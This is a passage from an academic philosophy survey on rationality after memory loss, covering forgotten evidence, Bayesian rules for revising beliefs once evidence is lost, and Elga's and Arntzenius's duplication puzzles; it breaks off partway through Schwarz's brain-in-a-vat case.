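If people follow Harman's advice, they will have many beliefs whose grounds they can't remember. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives the example of knowing that Fred's name is Fred without remembering who told you. Such beliefs usually seem rational, and the problem of forgotten evidence is to explain why.

In Schwarz's version, a renowned biologist tells you that frogs have three livers. Years later you still believe it but have forgotten how you came to believe it. This looks like a counterexample to evidentialism, because the belief seems rational even though you no longer have the evidence for it.

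Schwarz reports Kevin McCain's 2015 reply that the surviving belief is itself evidence. If you generally form beliefs about animals on good grounds, then having this one is evidence that you once had good grounds for it, and evidence that you had evidence for a claim is also evidence for the claim.

The substitute evidence may be weaker than the original. Suppose the biologist's word supported a credence of 0.99, but only nine in ten of your beliefs about animal anatomy are true. If you have nothing else to go on, your surviving belief supports a credence of about 0.9. Evidentialism then requires you to become less confident, even though you have learned nothing against the biologist. McCain's reply shows how you can still be entitled to the belief, but not to your old level of confidence in it.

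Dogramaci also argues that any reason you could give for trusting your past beliefs in general would itself depend on past beliefs. He allows that trusting your own memory may be reasonable by default, without positive reasons, but then the surviving belief rests on something you have no evidence for.

Other philosophers hold that your past matters directly to whether your belief is justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, these "historical" theories include reliabilism and epistemic conservatism. Under reliabilism, a belief that was justified when it entered memory stays justified if a suitably reliable process preserves it. Under epistemic conservatism, having believed something gives you some reason to go on believing it. Both theories can explain, without appealing to any new evidence, why you may still believe the biologist.

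McCain's reply also helps explain what is special about the traveler in Shangri-La. A surviving belief is evidence only if you would have been less likely to have it had it been false. The traveler knows that his apparent memories fail this test. Someone who has never heard of memory implants has no such reason for suspicion, and may have as much evidence of this kind for an implanted belief as for a genuine one.

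### Can forgetting launder a bad belief?

People also forget their reasons for doubt. Suppose you saw boxes in the basement this morning, and your spouse then tells you the children have taken them all outside to build a fort. You forget what your spouse said and still believe the boxes are there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of forgotten defeat, where a "defeater" is a reason to doubt a belief or the grounds for it.

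Richard Feldman and Matthew McGrath think that your belief is now reasonable, because you no longer have any reason to drop it and suspending judgment would ignore your vivid recollection of the boxes. Others think that forgetting can't improve a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jackson's slogan "garbage in, garbage out", and reports Thomas Senor's argument that if losing your evidence doesn't make a belief worse, losing your reasons for doubt shouldn't make it better.

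Dogramaci sharpens the problem with the example of Joe, a coffee addict who comes to believe that coffee is good for him purely because he wishes it were, and who knows at the time that this is wishful thinking. Later he completely forgets how he formed the belief. If the belief is now rational, Joe has laundered it, as the mafia launders money. Dogramaci also imagines someone who believes something horrible about you or your family purely out of dislike for you. It is hard to accept that this belief could become rational just because the person has forgotten the dislike behind it.

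But if Joe's belief is still irrational, he can't easily fix it. He has no reason to revise it, and even new evidence won't fully correct it, because his new credence depends on his old one. Suppose wishful thinking gave him a credence of 0.9 when his evidence supported only 0.5. He then reads a study whose result is four times as likely if coffee is not good for him as if it is. His credence falls to about 0.69, but it would have fallen to 0.2 if he had started at 0.5. Telling him about the wishful thinking may not fully solve the problem either. Since he thinks that coffee is healthy, and careful thinkers are more likely than wishful ones to be right, he might reasonably suspect that what he was told is misleading.

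Dogramaci thinks we should forgive Joe and call his belief rational. He argues that we criticize people's reasoning to improve their habits of belief, and so make what they tell us more reliable. Criticizing Joe can't do that, because he remembers nothing of the episode that deserved criticism. Dogramaci infers that the word "irrational" doesn't apply to Joe's belief.

One worry is that criticizing Joe could still improve other people's habits. Dogramaci himself suspects that most criticism is about third parties, and he thinks such criticism can be especially effective. Calling Joe irrational might teach his friends not to believe things just because they are pleasant.

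Even if Dogramaci is right that Joe's belief is rational now, Joe is not a perfectly rational agent, because he once formed a belief by wishful thinking. Dogramaci's verdict is therefore compatible with the impossibility argument, which requires only that an agent who loses information falls short of the ideal. The argument does not require every belief that survives a loss of evidence to be irrational.

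### Better and worse ways to forget

Singer and colleagues used computer simulations to study how forgetting affects groups. Their agents discuss a yes-or-no question, such as whether a defendant is guilty, using 100 pieces of information that combine into arguments for one side or the other. In the basic version, the program creates 100 arguments, each from one to three pieces picked at random, and assigns each a side and a strength, with weak arguments more common than strong ones. Each of 25 agents starts with ten pieces. At every step, one agent shares a piece with everybody, and anyone whose memory is full must forget a piece to make room. Agents always believe whatever their remaining information supports on balance.

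The researchers compared agents that forgot at random, agents that forgot whatever would change their opinion least ("weight-minded" forgetting), and agents that favored information supporting their current view ("coherence-minded" forgetting). Depending on their sharing policy, agents shared a random piece of information, the piece that would most change the balance of what the group had already heard ("influential" sharing), or the piece that best supported their own side ("biased" sharing). The researchers measured success by the proportion of agents who reached the view that all the information together supports.

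When agents had unlimited memory, 88% got the answer right after 1,000 steps with influential sharing, 77% with random sharing and 63% with biased sharing. When they had room for only ten pieces, these differences shrank to about six percentage points or less. The researchers also varied group size, the number of arguments and memory capacity, running each combination 1,000 times. The table gives the averages for agents with limited memories after 1,000 steps.

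| How agents share | Correct with random forgetting | Gain from coherence-minded forgetting | Gain from weight-minded forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.1% | 11.0 points | 15.4 points |
| Influential | 59.0% | 9.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Biased | 65.2% | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |

Weight-minded forgetting did best regardless of how the agents shared information. By this stage, differences in forgetting explained 79 times as much of the variation in success as differences in sharing, though both explained very little of it. After ten steps, sharing had mattered more, by a factor of about 3.3. Singer and colleagues think forgetting matters more in the long run because its effects can be permanent. An agent who withholds information can still share it later, but the group can't recover information that everyone has forgotten.

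The model leaves out the problem of forgotten evidence, because its agents reconsider their opinion as soon as they lose a piece of evidence that supports it. Singer and colleagues also warn that what is best for a group may not be best for its members. Still, the results make it hard to treat all forgetting as bad luck, since some policies for forgetting lead to the truth more often than others. The results don't show that an ideal agent may forget, because the agents in the model forget only when their memory is full.

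### Falling short without being to blame

Carr agrees with Williamson that forgetting is unfortunate, but thinks it is *epistemically* unfortunate, which Carr regards as a gentler way of saying that it falls short of an epistemic ideal. No human can have infinitely precise credences either, but Bayesians still include them in the ideal. Carr sees no obvious reason to treat perfect memory differently.

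Carr compares the norms of rationality to traffic laws. You should not get a speeding ticket, but if you get one, you should pay it, and if you don't pay, you should go to your court hearing. A driver who pays promptly has done what the law now requires, but she has not been ideally law-abiding. Similarly, you should be coherent both at each time and over time, and if you can't manage both, you should at least be coherent at each time. Someone who forgets and then makes sensible use of what she has left may deserve no criticism, but she still falls short of the ideal.

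If the premise is about this ideal and not about blame, most of the excuses for forgetting don't count against it. A time-slice theorist can still object that someone who never learned a fact is also worse off than someone who knows it, and that nobody thinks this makes her less rational. Carr tentatively answers that norms of rationality concern the agent's state, not her environment. An ideal information gatherer isn't omniscient, because what she learns depends on the evidence she happens to receive, but she retains what she learns.

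That is a good reason to include a perfect memory among the ideal agent's own powers, but a weaker reason to require that her memories survive a drug or a machine. Carr would reply that the resulting gap is in the agent's mind, whatever caused it. But the guardians of Shangri-La are part of the traveler's environment, and even a perfect memory would not protect him from them.

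## Which rule for revising beliefs allows for lost evidence?

An agent who has lost evidence, whether through ordinary forgetting or because a machine erased the memory, still has to believe something. *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology* (Talbott, 1991) uses the example of a forgotten spaghetti dinner to show that conditionalization works badly in such cases.

Suppose you had spaghetti for dinner last night and are certain of it. You eat spaghetti about one night in ten, and you know that in a year you will have forgotten this meal. You will then have only your habits to go on, so it seems right that your confidence that you ate spaghetti on that date should be about 0.1.

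Let S be the claim that you ate spaghetti. Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so it requires you to stay certain of S whatever you learn during the year. Jeffrey's version of the rule has the same result, because your new credence is an average of your old conditional credences in S, which are all 1.

Starting just short of certainty hardly helps. To get from 0.99 to 0.1 by conditionalizing, you would need evidence that was 891 times as likely if you had eaten something else. Your blank memory is not such evidence, because you would have forgotten the meal whatever it was. Reflection also gives a strange result, since it requires you to have a credence of 0.1 today, while you still remember the meal, because you expect to have that credence in a year.

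Some philosophers accept conditionalization's verdict that you should remain certain. Meacham reports that he and Schwarz have both traced the intuition that your credence should be 0.1 to the assumption that your beliefs should fit the evidence you have now. That assumption conflicts with dynamic norms in general, so anyone who accepts such norms has reason to distrust the intuition. But this defends certainty only as an ideal. People do forget what they ate for dinner, and a rule that could guide their beliefs afterwards would be useful.

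### Starting again from an ur-prior

An ur-prior is a set of credences that takes no evidence into account. Under ur-prior conditionalization, you don't revise your old credences at all. You compute new ones from the ur-prior and the evidence you have at that moment:

Cr(H) = up(H | E)

Here "up" is the ur-prior and E is your total current evidence. Let S be the claim that you ate spaghetti last night, and let K be what you will still know in a year, including how often you eat spaghetti. Last night your evidence was K and S together, and up(S | K and S) = 1. In a year it will be K alone, and up(S | K) = 0.1. Your credence will drop because the calculation uses only the evidence you have at the time, not last night's certainty.

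This rule differs from conditionalization only when you have lost evidence or made a mistake. Otherwise, if you have evidence E₁ and then gain E₂, your new credence in H is up(H | E₁ and E₂), which equals your old credence in H given E₂.

Meacham sees the way ur-prior conditionalization handles mistakes as another advantage. When Joe, the coffee addict, read a study that counted against coffee, conditionalization left his confidence at 0.69, which was still too high. Ur-prior conditionalization lowers it to 0.2, because his wishful thinking was never part of his evidence.

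But where does the ur-prior come from? Meacham lists four common answers:

- It consists of the credences you ought to have if you had no evidence.
- It consists of the credences you actually started out with. This is hard to apply to people, since a newborn presumably has no opinion about spaghetti.
- It represents your evidential standards, meaning how you think evidence bears on hypotheses.
- It is whatever function correctly links your credences at different times.

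Meacham finds a version of the evidential-standards answer especially promising. Standards can also change. A physicist might come to care less about a theory's simplicity and more about how much it unifies, and so change her mind about two rival theories without new evidence. Conditionalization forbids such a change, but a rule based on evidential standards can allow it.

This rule might allow too much. Carr's agent thinks she comes from Orlando and a minute later thinks she comes from Paris, and the rule would permit this if her standards changed every minute. To count her as irrational, you need either a limit on how standards may change, which would be another norm that connects different times, or a single ur-prior that everybody must use.

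The effect on the impossibility argument depends on which agents the rule applies to. Meacham allows that conditionalization might describe ideal agents, who never lose evidence, while a different rule covers less idealized ones. In that case, the premise that a perfectly rational agent keeps what she has learned still stands. But if ur-prior conditionalization applies to ideal agents too, the premise is wrong about them. They would keep their certainties only because they still had the evidence, and if a memory wipe removed that evidence, they would no longer be required to stay certain.

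That escape works only if your current evidence depends on your current mental state. If genuine memories count as evidence but indistinguishable false ones don't, no agent can reliably follow the rule, for the same reason as in the case of the three chests.

### Comparing two times

Titelbaum's chapter *Generalized Conditionalization* (2012) presents stories about memory loss, and about the mere threat of it, as counterexamples to conditionalization. His replacement compares your credences at two times directly. Let G₁ be everything you are certain of at the first time but not at the second, and let G₂ be everything you are certain of at the second time but not at the first. Then, provided both conditional credences exist:

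Cr₁(H | G₂) = Cr₂(H | G₁)

Your credences at the two times should agree when, at each time, you suppose to be true whatever you are certain of only at the other. If you have lost no evidence, G₁ is empty and the formula reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

The dinner requires three times.

| Time | What you are certain of | Credence in spaghetti |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday afternoon | Your habits | 0.1 |
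| Last night, after the meal | Your habits, and that you ate spaghetti | 1 |
| A year later | Your habits | To be settled |

The first comparison is between last night and a year later, when the only relevant certainty you have lost is S itself. The formula therefore requires your credence in S last night to equal your later credence in S given S. Both are automatically 1, so this comparison leaves your later credence in S open.

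A year later, you have the same relevant certainties as you had yesterday afternoon, so your credence must again be 0.1. If you had found a receipt for pasta in the meantime, and thought such a receipt three times as likely on a spaghetti day as on any other, the formula would give 0.25, which is your afternoon credence in S conditional on finding the receipt.

What you believed last night still constrains your other beliefs after you forget the meal. Suppose that last night, when you remembered eating spaghetti, you were 0.6 confident that the stain on your shirt was tomato sauce. If you've learned nothing more about the stain a year later, you should still be 0.6 confident that it was tomato sauce, on the supposition that you ate spaghetti.

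An agent with a fixed ur-prior obeys the formula automatically if her evidence consists of her certainties. Each side of the formula then equals the ur-prior credence in H given everything she is certain of at either time. Titelbaum's rule gives this result without an account of where the ur-prior comes from. Bradley (2020), in *Bayesianism and self-doubt*, similarly argues that after a memory loss you should return to priors you had at an earlier time, and extends this approach to doubts about your own reasoning.

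However, the rule needs a suitable earlier time to go back to, and there is none if a head injury makes you forget something you were certain of for as long as you had credences. The rule also works only with certainties. If you were 0.99 confident that you ate spaghetti and no certainty changed, the formula would keep you at 0.99 a year later. You can avoid this by adding a lost certainty, such as how the meal tasted, but then the answer depends on how you describe the case. In *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, Rescorla similarly objects that none of Titelbaum's rules handles changes in confidence that don't come from changes in certainty.

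An agent can satisfy Generalized Conditionalization, a dynamic norm, despite a memory wipe, since a wiped agent can have a credence of 0.1 whatever she ate. This counts against the view that taking dynamic norms seriously means requiring a perfect memory, but it doesn't refute the requirement itself, because the rule governs the credences an agent has after a loss. Someone who lost a year of memories every night could satisfy it by returning each morning to the credences she had a year earlier. A defender of perfect memory can therefore accept the rule and still hold that the loss itself falls short of the ideal.

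### Rules for a single moment

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden thinks we should give up all norms that link a person's beliefs at different times. He begins with two cases. Frank is a physicist who changes his favorite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. At a conference in Frankfurt, different physicists favor those same interpretations. Frank seems irrational and the physicists at the conference don't, which suggests that you have to agree with yourself over time in a way that you don't have to agree with other people.

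Hedden rejects that explanation. The physicists may disagree because they have different evidence, and if they had the same evidence, they would have to agree too. Frank is at fault because his opinions change while his evidence stays the same, and at most one of those opinions can be right for that evidence.

Hedden holds that what you ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what you believe at other times. The past can still matter indirectly, by affecting your present mental state. Hedden also holds that your beliefs about your own past or future opinions have no more weight than your beliefs about other people's opinions.

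One argument for a rule that uses only present evidence comes from puzzles about personal identity. A machine in New York scans a woman and vaporizes her, and at the same moment creates an exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether one, both or neither of the duplicates is the original woman. Conditionalization ties a duplicate's credences to the original woman's only if the two are the same person, so you would have to settle that dispute before working out what either duplicate should believe. Hedden thinks you can work this out from each duplicate's present evidence alone.

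A defender of conditionalization could appeal to psychological continuity instead of personal identity. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and that nobody has explained how a predecessor who is only half continuous with you should constrain your credences. He also asks why continuity should matter at all, since it isn't evidence about the question you are considering. Schwarz answers that whenever one belief state develops from another, we can ask how the change should go, whether or not the same person exists before and after it. This answers the worry about identity better than the worry about degrees.

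Hedden replaces conditionalization with a norm on what you should believe given the evidence you have now. In the dinner example, the norm works like an ur-prior that everybody shares. Your evidence supported certainty last night, and in a year it will support a credence of 0.1.

The drawback of this rule is that it requires each body of evidence to support exactly one set of credences. If two ur-priors were acceptable, Frank could use one at breakfast and the other at lunch, and be rational both times. But people who weigh simplicity and unification differently seem able to disagree reasonably on the same evidence. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts to replace dynamic norms with norms for a single time fail, and sketches another attempt that borrows from them.

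If Hedden is right, the first premise of the impossibility argument is false. On this view, a perfectly rational agent has to fit her beliefs to her present evidence, which she can still do after her memory is erased. The ideal is no less demanding, but it doesn't require her to keep her memories.

### What if you throw the evidence away?

Carr objects that norms for a single time excuse the man who discards a study that counts against his view of capital punishment. Suppose he begins with a credence of 0.8 that capital punishment deters crime, and the study's result is four times as likely if it doesn't deter crime as if it does. He should lower his credence to 0.5. Once he has discarded the study, Hedden's norm requires him to go back to 0.8. Ur-prior conditionalization and Generalized Conditionalization also give 0.8, because his position after the loss has the same structure as yours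 in the dinner example, where they give 0.1.

So you can't both accept 0.1 for the dinner and blame the man for his credence of 0.8. If he is at fault, it must be for how he lost the study, and Hedden's theory doesn't obviously account for that kind of fault. Hedden does distinguish what a person ought to believe from whether they are rational, and suggests that a rational person is one who tends to have justified beliefs. But the man's beliefs may be justified at every moment. Generalized Conditionalization is at least compatible with a separate norm against biased loss of evidence.

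Another problem is what counts as the evidence you have now. If it consists of how things feel to you now, including your memories, you have very little. Carr points out that few of your beliefs could rest on the memory experiences you can call up at any one moment, so a rule based on them would make nearly everyone irrational. For example, Weatherson knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, but he didn't see them win and can't remember finding out. He counts the fact itself as evidence he still has.

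Hedden could take a similar approach, since he allows that your evidence might be everything you know, with knowledge counted as a mental state. But this makes the agent from Orlando and Paris harder to criticize. Carr notes that if evidence is knowledge, the agent's evidence changes whenever her beliefs do, because she stops knowing whatever she stops believing. A norm that requires beliefs to fit the evidence would then fail to identify what is wrong with her. So a narrow account of present evidence counts ordinary people as irrational, but an account broad enough to avoid this may not count her as irrational either.

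### A rule that doesn't apply to forgetting

Rescorla keeps the equation in conditionalization but narrows the conditions under which it applies. His initial reasons do not concern memory.

You are about to see a vase, and you give credence 1/4 to its being blue, 1/4 to its being green, and 1/2 to its being neither. A is the claim that the vase is green and a certain fair coin landed heads. In dim light the vase looks green, and you become certain that it is blue or green, and 0.99 confident that it is green. The strongest claim you are newly certain of is "blue or green", and conditionalizing on that would give A a credence of 1/4. But your credence in A should be 0.495, half of your 0.99 credence that the vase is green.

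Your new certainty did not cause the whole change, because your glance also shifted credence from blue to green. Rescorla therefore adds a causal condition. It applies when you become certain of one possibility in a set of rivals that covers every case, such as blue, green and neither. You should conditionalize on that possibility if your new credences in those possibilities caused all the other changes in your credences.

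Memory loss doesn't meet this condition. When you forget the spaghetti, your credence falls because you have lost a memory, not because you have become certain of something new. Some authors think that anyone who forgets something she was certain of clearly violates conditionalization. Rescorla replies that you don't violate a norm in circumstances where it doesn't apply. He says the same of the Shangri-La traveler, who loses his certainty without learning anything new.

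This removes a counterexample but does not supply the right answer. Rescorla's rule does not favor a probability of 0.1 over 0.9 for the forgotten dinner, and he leaves it to others to find further norms for such cases. The man who discards the study and the agent who changes her belief about her hometown every minute also don't violate the rule, as long as no new certainty caused the changes.

If Rescorla is right, you can't derive a duty to remember from conditionalization, so a defender of the impossibility argument's first premise must argue for it separately. Carr's broader norm, that only new evidence should change your beliefs, would support the premise, but the norm is more controversial.

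### Planning around your own mistakes

The rules so far assume that you can follow them. Isaacs and Russell (2022) drop that assumption in *Updating Without Evidence*. The best credences would be 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, but it is a bad plan to aim for them if you can't tell which claims are true. They propose choosing the plan with the highest expected accuracy, given how you would actually carry it out.

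In one of their cases, you are waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be your friend or a similar-looking stranger. You always recognize your friend. But when a stranger comes in, half the time you react as you planned to react to your friend, and you can't tell that this has happened.

Let a be the credence in "this is my friend" that you plan to have if it is your friend, and b the credence you plan to have if it is a stranger. Your expected Brier loss is:

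½(1 − a)² + ¼a² + ¼b²

The middle term covers strangers you mistake for your friend. The table compares four plans.

| Plan | Credence planned for your friend (a) | Credence planned for a stranger (b) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the truth | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fit belief to evidence | 1 | 1/2 | 0.31 |
| Ignore who comes in | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Best plan | 2/3 | 0 | 0.17 |

The plan in the second row treats seeing your friend as conclusive evidence and seeing a stranger as leaving both possibilities open. It does worse than ignoring who comes in, because it makes you certain of a falsehood a quarter of the time. Isaacs and Russell point out that the best plan doesn't involve conditionalizing on anything. If your friend comes in, your credence rises from 1/2 to 2/3 without your becoming certain of anything new. Schwarz had proposed a related model for an agent with an unreliable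 temperature sensor. He credits Isaacs and Russell with proofs, missing from his own paper, that their updates maximize expected accuracy.

The same method applies to the dinner. If no trace of the meal will survive, you will have the same credence in spaghetti whatever you ate, and the best choice is 0.1, with an expected loss of 0.09. If a vague hunch will survive and will be right 80% of the time, the best plan is a credence of about 0.31 when the hunch favors spaghetti and about 0.03 when it doesn't, with an expected loss of about 0.075. Rules that work only with certainties are hard to apply to this sort of partial forgetting, which is surely the usual sort.

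But these figures, like those for the Shangri-La traveler, are expectations calculated from before the event. If you make your plan after dinner, the best plan is to be certain a year later that you had spaghetti, whatever your hunches. To justify a credence of 0.1, you need some reason to judge the plan from before the meal.

The method also doesn't always select a single plan. Isaacs and Russell imagine someone so anxious about his brother's admission to music school that he can only have credences of 0, 1/2 or 1. When admission is 90% likely, he minimizes expected Brier loss by becoming certain of it. But on a logarithmic measure of inaccuracy, which puts no limit on the penalty for certainty in a falsehood, he should stay at 1/2. So if a drug or an injury limits the credences a person can have, her best plan may depend on how she weighs the risk of serious error.

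Isaacs and Russell compare the enterprise to designing a robot with the most accurate beliefs possible from a stock of parts. This resembles Schwarz's architectural reading of norms, but it makes the standard relative to the parts. A forgetful agent can be the best machine anyone could build from forgetful parts. If any parts are allowed, the best machine is omniscient, and hardly anyone thinks rationality requires omniscience. The first premise of the impossibility argument needs a standard between these two, with perfect memory but ordinary eyesight, and its defenders have to explain why they draw the line there.

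### Why start from your own past?

In 2000, David Christensen raised a more basic doubt about dynamic norms. Suppose you know that your credence in some claim was 0.9 yesterday, and that two people whose judgment you trust at least as much as your own had credences of 0.5 and 0.4. A simple average would be 0.6. Epistemic impartiality seems to require you to treat the three opinions alike, rather than begin today from 0.9 just because that number was yours.

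The objection also applies to Generalized Conditionalization, since under that rule you return to your own afternoon credence in spaghetti rather than your neighbor's. It applies to ur-priors if each person has her own. It doesn't apply to Hedden's view, because impartiality is part of that view.

Part of the objection is easy to answer. If you learn today what the other two think, that is new evidence, and conditionalizing on it may well move you toward them. It is harder to explain why your own earlier credences should determine how far you move. Schwarz can repeat that dynamic norms govern a process that starts from your own earlier state, not a choice among three sets of credences from a neutral position.

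To show what we would lose without such norms, Schwarz imagines a creature made of one-second segments of many rational agents, in random order. It would start a sentence about one topic and end it on another, and it could never finish a meal or walk to the library. He thinks we wouldn't recognize it as an agent, let alone a rational one.

Hedden expects that people who follow his norms at each moment will usually have coherent attitudes over time, because their evidence is fairly stable. The stitched creature's evidence is not, so he could say that each one-second stage of it is rational but that the stages together are not an agent. The example suggests that rational agency requires some continuity, but it supports requiring only a modest amount, since a creature that forgot only its dinners could still reach the library.

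If conditionalization is a norm on the process of changing beliefs, a violation is a defect in that process. Rescorla stresses that it doesn't follow that the resulting beliefs are defective. You can therefore think both that 0.1 is the right credence for someone who has forgotten the meal and that an ideal mind would not have forgotten it.

Whether a memory wipe counts as a failure of rationality depends largely on where the process of revising beliefs begins. Rescorla's rule applies even when a pill or a bump on the head makes you certain of something, and it governs only how your other credences respond. A norm for lost evidence could work the same way. It would apply after the wipe and require the agent to bring her remaining credences into line with the evidence she has left, as Generalized Conditionalization does. An agent could comply with that norm however often somebody wiped her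 memory. Schwarz's ideal agents never lose information, so for him the process has already gone wrong before the agent adjusts her credences.

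## What should you believe after you have been copied?

Unlike forgetting and memory replacement, which take information away, copying leaves you with every memory you had. But you know that somebody else seems to remember the same life.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The best-known case is in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battle station on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The Force has built a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the station in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup does not surrender within ten minutes, the Force will torture him.

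Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't stay certain that he is Dr. Evil once he learns that he has been copied. He should have a credence of 1/2 that he is Dup, the copy, and so he should surrender, because the threat is against Dup.

An obvious objection is that Dr. Evil should trust his memory of growing up as a young villain. Elga agrees that you should normally trust your memory, but not when your other beliefs undermine it. If you are sure that you forget being tickled within five minutes, then having no memory of a recent tickling is no evidence that you weren't tickled. Dr. Evil is sure that two people have his memories and that one of them is wrong about whose they are. He can still trust the memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but he can't conclude from them that he is Dr. Evil.

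Elga's general principle is that you should divide your credence equally between predicaments that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. Because the principle is restricted to one world, you don't have to take seriously the idea that you are a brain in a vat just because such a brain could have had your experiences. But Elga retells Hartry Field's story of a maintenance man who is dusting some brains in vats and notices that their program is labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of those brains are in states just like his own, he ought to wonder whether he is one of them.

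Elga admits some discomfort with the consequences of this view. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his station with hundreds of brains in his own mental state, each due to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then have to think he was probably one of those brains and that surrendering was the greater risk. The Force could respond by creating thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil could then create millions.

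### A coin toss and a coma

Elga also argues for the principle with a simpler case, in which researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. Al knows the whole plan in advance, and he and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. Let a be the credence Al should have, on waking, that he is Al.

To show that a is 1/2, Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it during the night and make the duplicate whatever the result. He then makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes:

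1. It should be 10%.
2. It should still be 10% on the supposition that he is Al.
3. It should still be 10% on the supposition that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The first two claims make the toss and Al's identity independent, so each of the four possibilities gets the product of two credences.

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
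| Heads | 0.1a | 0.1(1 − a) |
| Tails | 0.9a | 0.9(1 − a) |

The third claim concerns only the top left and bottom right cells:

0.1a / [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] = 0.1

This equation holds only if a = 1/2.

Most people would grant the first two claims. Elga defends the third with a variant in which only one of the two wakes up. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and keep the duplicate in a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, which is the supposition in the third claim.

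Elga thinks this person's credence in heads should be 10%, because he has neither gained nor lost information about the toss. He knew all along that somebody would wake up feeling like this. If he trusted his memories, he would conclude that he was Al, and therefore that the coin had landed heads and he had escaped the coma. But Al could have predicted that whoever woke up would feel relieved, whether or not the relief was justified.

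### Is the argument circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept the first two claims and the comparison with the coma, but reject the figure of 10%. In their view, the person who wakes has lost information, because he no longer knows who he is, but has also gained some, because he knows that his identity is now correlated with the result of the toss. What he should believe about the coin therefore depends on how likely he already thought it was that he was Al.

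The formula above gives his credence in heads for any value of a.

| Credence that he is Al (a) | Credence in heads if only one of them wakes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 |

The credence stays at 10% only when a is 1/2. Azhar and colleagues conclude that Elga assumed what he set out to prove. They still consider equal credences reasonable because Al has no evidence favoring either answer, but they deny that he can deduce them.

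Jones and Müller (2025) also find, in an appendix to *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, that the laws of probability don't imply equal credences. They compare the case to a lottery. Suppose you learn that either the coin landed heads and you won the lottery, or it landed tails and you lost. You should become almost certain of tails, although the lottery had nothing to do with the coin. So it is not absurd in general for an unrelated question to affect what you should believe about a coin toss. Elga's result also requires the assumption that Al and the duplicate are on an equal footing, unlike winning and losing.

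The objection shows that the argument is not a proof, but the coma case still illustrates a drawback of rejecting equal credences. Suppose the researchers run the experiment on 1,000 sleepers, and everyone who wakes is sure of being the original. About 900 of those who wake will be duplicates, who will all be wrong about both who they are and how the coin landed. Such certainty looks like a bad policy. But someone who favors it can reply that every original who wakes is right, and ask why the duplicates' mistakes should count against the originals.

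Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects instead that principles like Elga's confuse risk with uncertainty. As Azhar and colleagues summarize it, a coin toss is risky because you have good reason to assign it a particular probability, but Al has no comparable reason to assign a probability to being the duplicate. In the coma case, his credence in heads depends on how likely he is to be the duplicate, so perhaps he should have a range of credences in heads instead of a single number. Van Fraassen suggested something similar for the traveler in Shangri-La. Even on this view, Al would no longer be certain who he is.

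### When the coin decides whether there is a duplicate

In *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection*, Arntzenius considers cases where a coin toss affects how many people there are. He argues through a series of duplication scenarios that your credence that a fair coin landed heads should end up at 1/3. His reasoning can be reconstructed with three cases. In each, the coin is fair and Al knows the plan.

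- **The duplicate goes back to sleep.** The researchers make a duplicate whatever the coin does, and both people wake up. An hour later, if the coin landed heads, the researchers put the duplicate back to sleep. On waking, Al should give a credence of 1/4 to each combination of heads or tails with being Al or the duplicate. If he is still awake after the hour, he can rule out being the duplicate after heads. Three equally likely possibilities remain, so his credence in heads is 1/3.
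- **The duplicate never wakes.** The researchers make a duplicate either way, but don't wake him if the coin lands heads. Al now has, as soon as he wakes, all the information that previously took him an hour to get. His credence in heads should again be 1/3.
- **The duplicate never exists.** If the coin lands heads, the researchers don't make a duplicate. It is hard to see why an unconscious body in another room should have made any difference to Al, so his credence in heads should still be 1/3.

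This reasoning depends on the assumption that the order in which evidence arrives does not matter. In the first case, Al finds out that he is awake and, an hour later, that he is not the duplicate of a heads toss. In the second, he finds out both together. If only his total evidence counts, he should reach the same credence either way. Arntzenius also relies on this assumption in his treatment of Sleeping Beauty, and says that Cian Dorr had the idea independently.

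The assumption is harmless for ordinary evidence, because conditionalizing on two facts gives the same result in either order. But Al went to sleep sure of who he was and with a credence of 1/2 in heads, and he woke up exactly as he had expected. The night before, he could not have conditionalized on any evidence that would take him to 1/3. Arntzenius accepts this and holds that a rational person in this case violates both conditionalization and Reflection.

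A blog post, *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, disagrees, arguing that none of his cases requires more than conditionalizing on evidence. That may be right if Al starts afresh from an ur-prior that covers everyone he might turn out to be. But conditionalizing isn't enough if he starts from the credences he had when he went to bed, because those gave no credence to his being the duplicate.

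Arntzenius knows that some people will insist that you should stay certain you are on Earth, even if you know that a perfect duplicate of you will appear on Mars at midnight. He disagrees, but his main conclusion requires only the weaker claim that you are permitted to become less certain. That claim is enough to show that a rational person can violate conditionalization, but not that she has to.

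### Building a brain in a vat

Schwarz is one of those who would stay certain. In his case Vat, you build a duplicate of your brain and keep it alive in a vat. You start work on Monday, with no real doubt that you are an ordinary person with a body. The duplicate is ready by Friday, and as soon as you switch it on, it has the same kinds of experiences and apparent memories as you.

Three assumptions together imply that your evidence on Friday supports a credence of about 1/2 that you are the ordinary person:

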